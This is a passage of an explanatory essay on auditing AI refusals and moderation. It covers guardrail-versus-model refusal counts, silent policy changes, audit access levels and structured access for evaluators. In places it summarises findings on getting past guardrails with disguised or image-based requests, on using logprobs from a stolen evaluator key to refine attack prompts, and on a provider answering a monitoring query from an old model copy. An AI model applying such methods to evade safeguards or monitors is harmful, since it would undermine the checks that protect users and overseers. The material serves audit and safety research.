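Researchers who study what models won't discuss also often can't tell whether a refusal came from a guardrail or from the model itself. A company can change a guardrail in an afternoon, but changing the model's own behaviour usually means retraining it or rewriting its instructions, so researchers would infer different things about company policy from each kind of refusal.

In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Of about 156,000 responses, 3.3% were refusals. The researchers attributed a refusal to moderation rules if it was an error message or a stock phrase that recurred word for word, and otherwise to the model's training. This is a sensible guess, but a model can also produce identical refusals without a moderation rule. The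 researchers found that refusals and omissions mostly concerned figures from the provider's home region.

They also had to query Gemini a second time because the existing answers came from Google's developer interface with all the adjustable safety filters off, a setting app users can't choose. Researchers who have more control than the public can easily end up studying a different version of the product from the one the public uses.

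Policies also change between studies. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had said it would. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing far more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing abortion pills. The timing alone can't show why either change happened.

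In August 2026, *0%, 45%, or 99%* tested a guardrail in front of two open models, with 100 harmful requests per test. It counted the guardrail's blocks separately from the models' own refusals and showed how much information is lost when only the total is reported.

| What the guardrail could read | Guardrail's blocks | Model's refusals | Guardrail's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing harmful, because the request was in an image | 0 | All | 0% |
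| The disguised request that the attacker sent | 28 to 30 | 34 to 44 | 41% to 45% |
| The original request, without its disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The three set-ups would have the same description in an ordinary results table. The third can't occur in a real product, because a guardrail receives only what the user sends, but some published evaluations use it.

The split between guardrail blocks and model refusals matters when a company puts the same guardrail in front of a different model. In a test of 100 requests in images, a text-only guardrail blocked none, but the model behind it refused 91. With a guardrail that could read images, the guardrail blocked 99 and the model refused the other one. The two systems therefore looked about equally safe. When a more compliant model was used, it gave harmful answers to about 60% of the requests behind a text-only guardrail and 2% behind one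 that could read images.

These researchers ran the guardrails themselves, so they could count the blocks exactly. On a commercial service, outsiders depend on what the provider labels. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, logged blocks by providers' classifiers separately, because nothing said earlier in a conversation can change them. If providers gave every refusal the same wording and code, as cryptography's rule recommends, studies like this could no longer tell those blocks from the model's own refusals. Such studies are already difficult to repeat. Only one of the nine models in Jordan's study had a name that refers to a fixed version, so the other eight may have changed by the time anyone runs the experiment again.

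### Are queries enough for an audit?

Some researchers argue that queries alone can't support a serious audit, even if the provider labels every refusal. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Kolt and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. With black-box access, auditors can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations, and the ability to fine-tune the model. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

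Their main argument concerns rare failures. If an auditor sends 3,000 random queries and finds no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times daily. More queries lower that limit slowly and provide little evidence about inputs an attacker has chosen carefully. An auditor with the weights can search for failures directly, or fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training. Black-box auditors also can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it, so they run into the problem in the table above.

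Access to a model's internals can sometimes provide evidence that the model doesn't behave in a certain way. Suppose an auditor worries that a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. Queries can turn up examples, but finding none proves little. According to Casper and colleagues, there would be better evidence that the model doesn't do this if a classifier with access to its internal calculations couldn't tell conservative users from liberal ones. They acknowledge that the tools for this are still imperfect.

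A practising auditor disagreed within weeks, in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024). The post argues that an audit should establish whether a system harms people, and that the engineers who fix the system should find the cause. It says an auditor who did both would have a conflict of interest. It also argues that auditors can use records of how the system treated real people, so they don't have to guess at relevant inputs.

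That works well for a system that has already screened thousands of patients or job applicants, but less well for a new language model, which has no such records before its release, or for a failure that appears only when someone looks for it. The two sides mostly have different audits in mind. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, calling black-box access the minimum for an informative audit and noting that it carries fewer risks than stronger kinds of access.

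Logprobs would help even an auditor who accepts that minimum. Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions and the model has a 70% chance of getting each one right. If the auditor asks each question once, the score will vary by about 4.6 percentage points between runs by chance. An auditor who can read the probability of the right letter gets 70% every time, apart from small fluctuations in the logprobs. That auditor would easily notice a drop to 67% after an update, which chance variation could otherwise hide.

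### Access for approved outsiders

Companies usually object that deeper access could expose trade secrets or help people misuse the model, and the risk is real. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that an evaluator with logprobs could work out a model's hidden size, as Carlini's team did. An evaluator with a version that doesn't refuse requests could use it to help with a cyberattack.

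Casper and colleagues reply that other industries handle similar risks. Auditors could run tests through a special interface without receiving the weights, though this is still a research problem because some combinations of harmless-looking outputs would let an auditor reconstruct them. Auditors could also work on the company's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts could forbid disclosure, as they do for financial auditors. The paper adds that a company's own employees may be the greater risk, since competitors regularly recruit them.

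Such arrangements are generally called structured access. In an early proposal from 2023, Bucknall and Trager suggested giving outside researchers more access than the public gets, through interfaces the company controls. Since then, a few organizations have received deeper access than ordinary customers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) names two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research. It describes access to models' internals as "highly limited" and access in general as dependent on the developer's discretion.

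Time is short as well. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies that sign it to give external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. It doesn't say what that means in practice, except that it may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" processes. Charnock and colleagues propose a reading:

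| Standard in the code | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best practice | Queries and answers, sometimes with the reasoning | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| State of the art | Some internal information, such as logprobs | Substantial | A large improvement in abilities |
| More innovative | Internal calculations and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | A release that depends on the results |

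On this reading, a company could meet the lowest standard without showing evaluators any logprobs. AEF-1, a separate standard for external evaluations, requires "sufficient technical access" for whatever the evaluators are testing, which is also open to interpretation.

These levels are meant for evaluations of dangerous abilities, so they don't help a university group tracking refusals about abortion or a customer who suspects an unannounced change. The cybersecurity programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI don't help either, since they aren't meant for research on moderation. The logprob and moderation studies had to rely on what any paying customer could see.

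The contracts also mainly protect the company. Non-disclosure agreements and rules of engagement keep its secrets safe, but they don't protect outside researchers who have no contract. If their tests resemble an attack, these researchers can lose their accounts under the same rules as attackers.

A stolen evaluator's key could undo much of what a provider gains by hiding scores. The thief could use logprobs to improve a prompt, then send the finished prompt through an ordinary account, if the same model and filters serve the public. Limiting queries wouldn't necessarily help, because the audit by Miao and colleagues takes 250 requests, while attackers in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests needed only about 100 when they could see logits.

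Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and give each evaluator only the access their role requires. Monitoring could require very little access. For example, a key that returned logprobs only when the input was the letter "x" would be almost useless to a thief, who couldn't change the input. But the provider could then hide changes to the model by answering that one query from an old copy.

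### Using an open model instead

Researchers who can't get enough access to a commercial model can download an open-weight one. They can then see every logit, change the weights, and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. They can also be sure that no hidden filter has interfered, which is why *0%, 45%, or 99%* used open models for its main comparison.

Some results from open models carry over to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from searches on open models. An attack that carries over shows that the closed model has the weakness, but a failed attack is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a search on the closed model itself might still have succeeded.

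Details learned from one endpoint often don't carry over to another. Chauvin and colleagues tested whether prompts that produced a tie on one endpoint also did so on others. When two providers served the same model, a tie on one raised the odds of a tie on the other by a factor of 2.4. For different models, the factor was 1.07, which is almost no relationship. Infrastructure can matter as much as the model, as it did for the cache attacks that worked on researchers' own servers but not on commercial services.

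An open model is least useful for questions about a company's decisions. Noels and colleagues found that refusal patterns differed between providers, and Dai and colleagues found that they changed within weeks. Researchers could not have learned from an open model that GPT-5 had started refusing text about medication abortion.

Researchers also need to run the open model themselves. If they rent it from a provider, they again can't be sure that it hasn't changed, since most of the silent changes that logprobs revealed were on rented open models. But the largest open models need more hardware than many research groups have. Gao and colleagues observed in 2024 that most people who wanted to use Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest, had to rent it.
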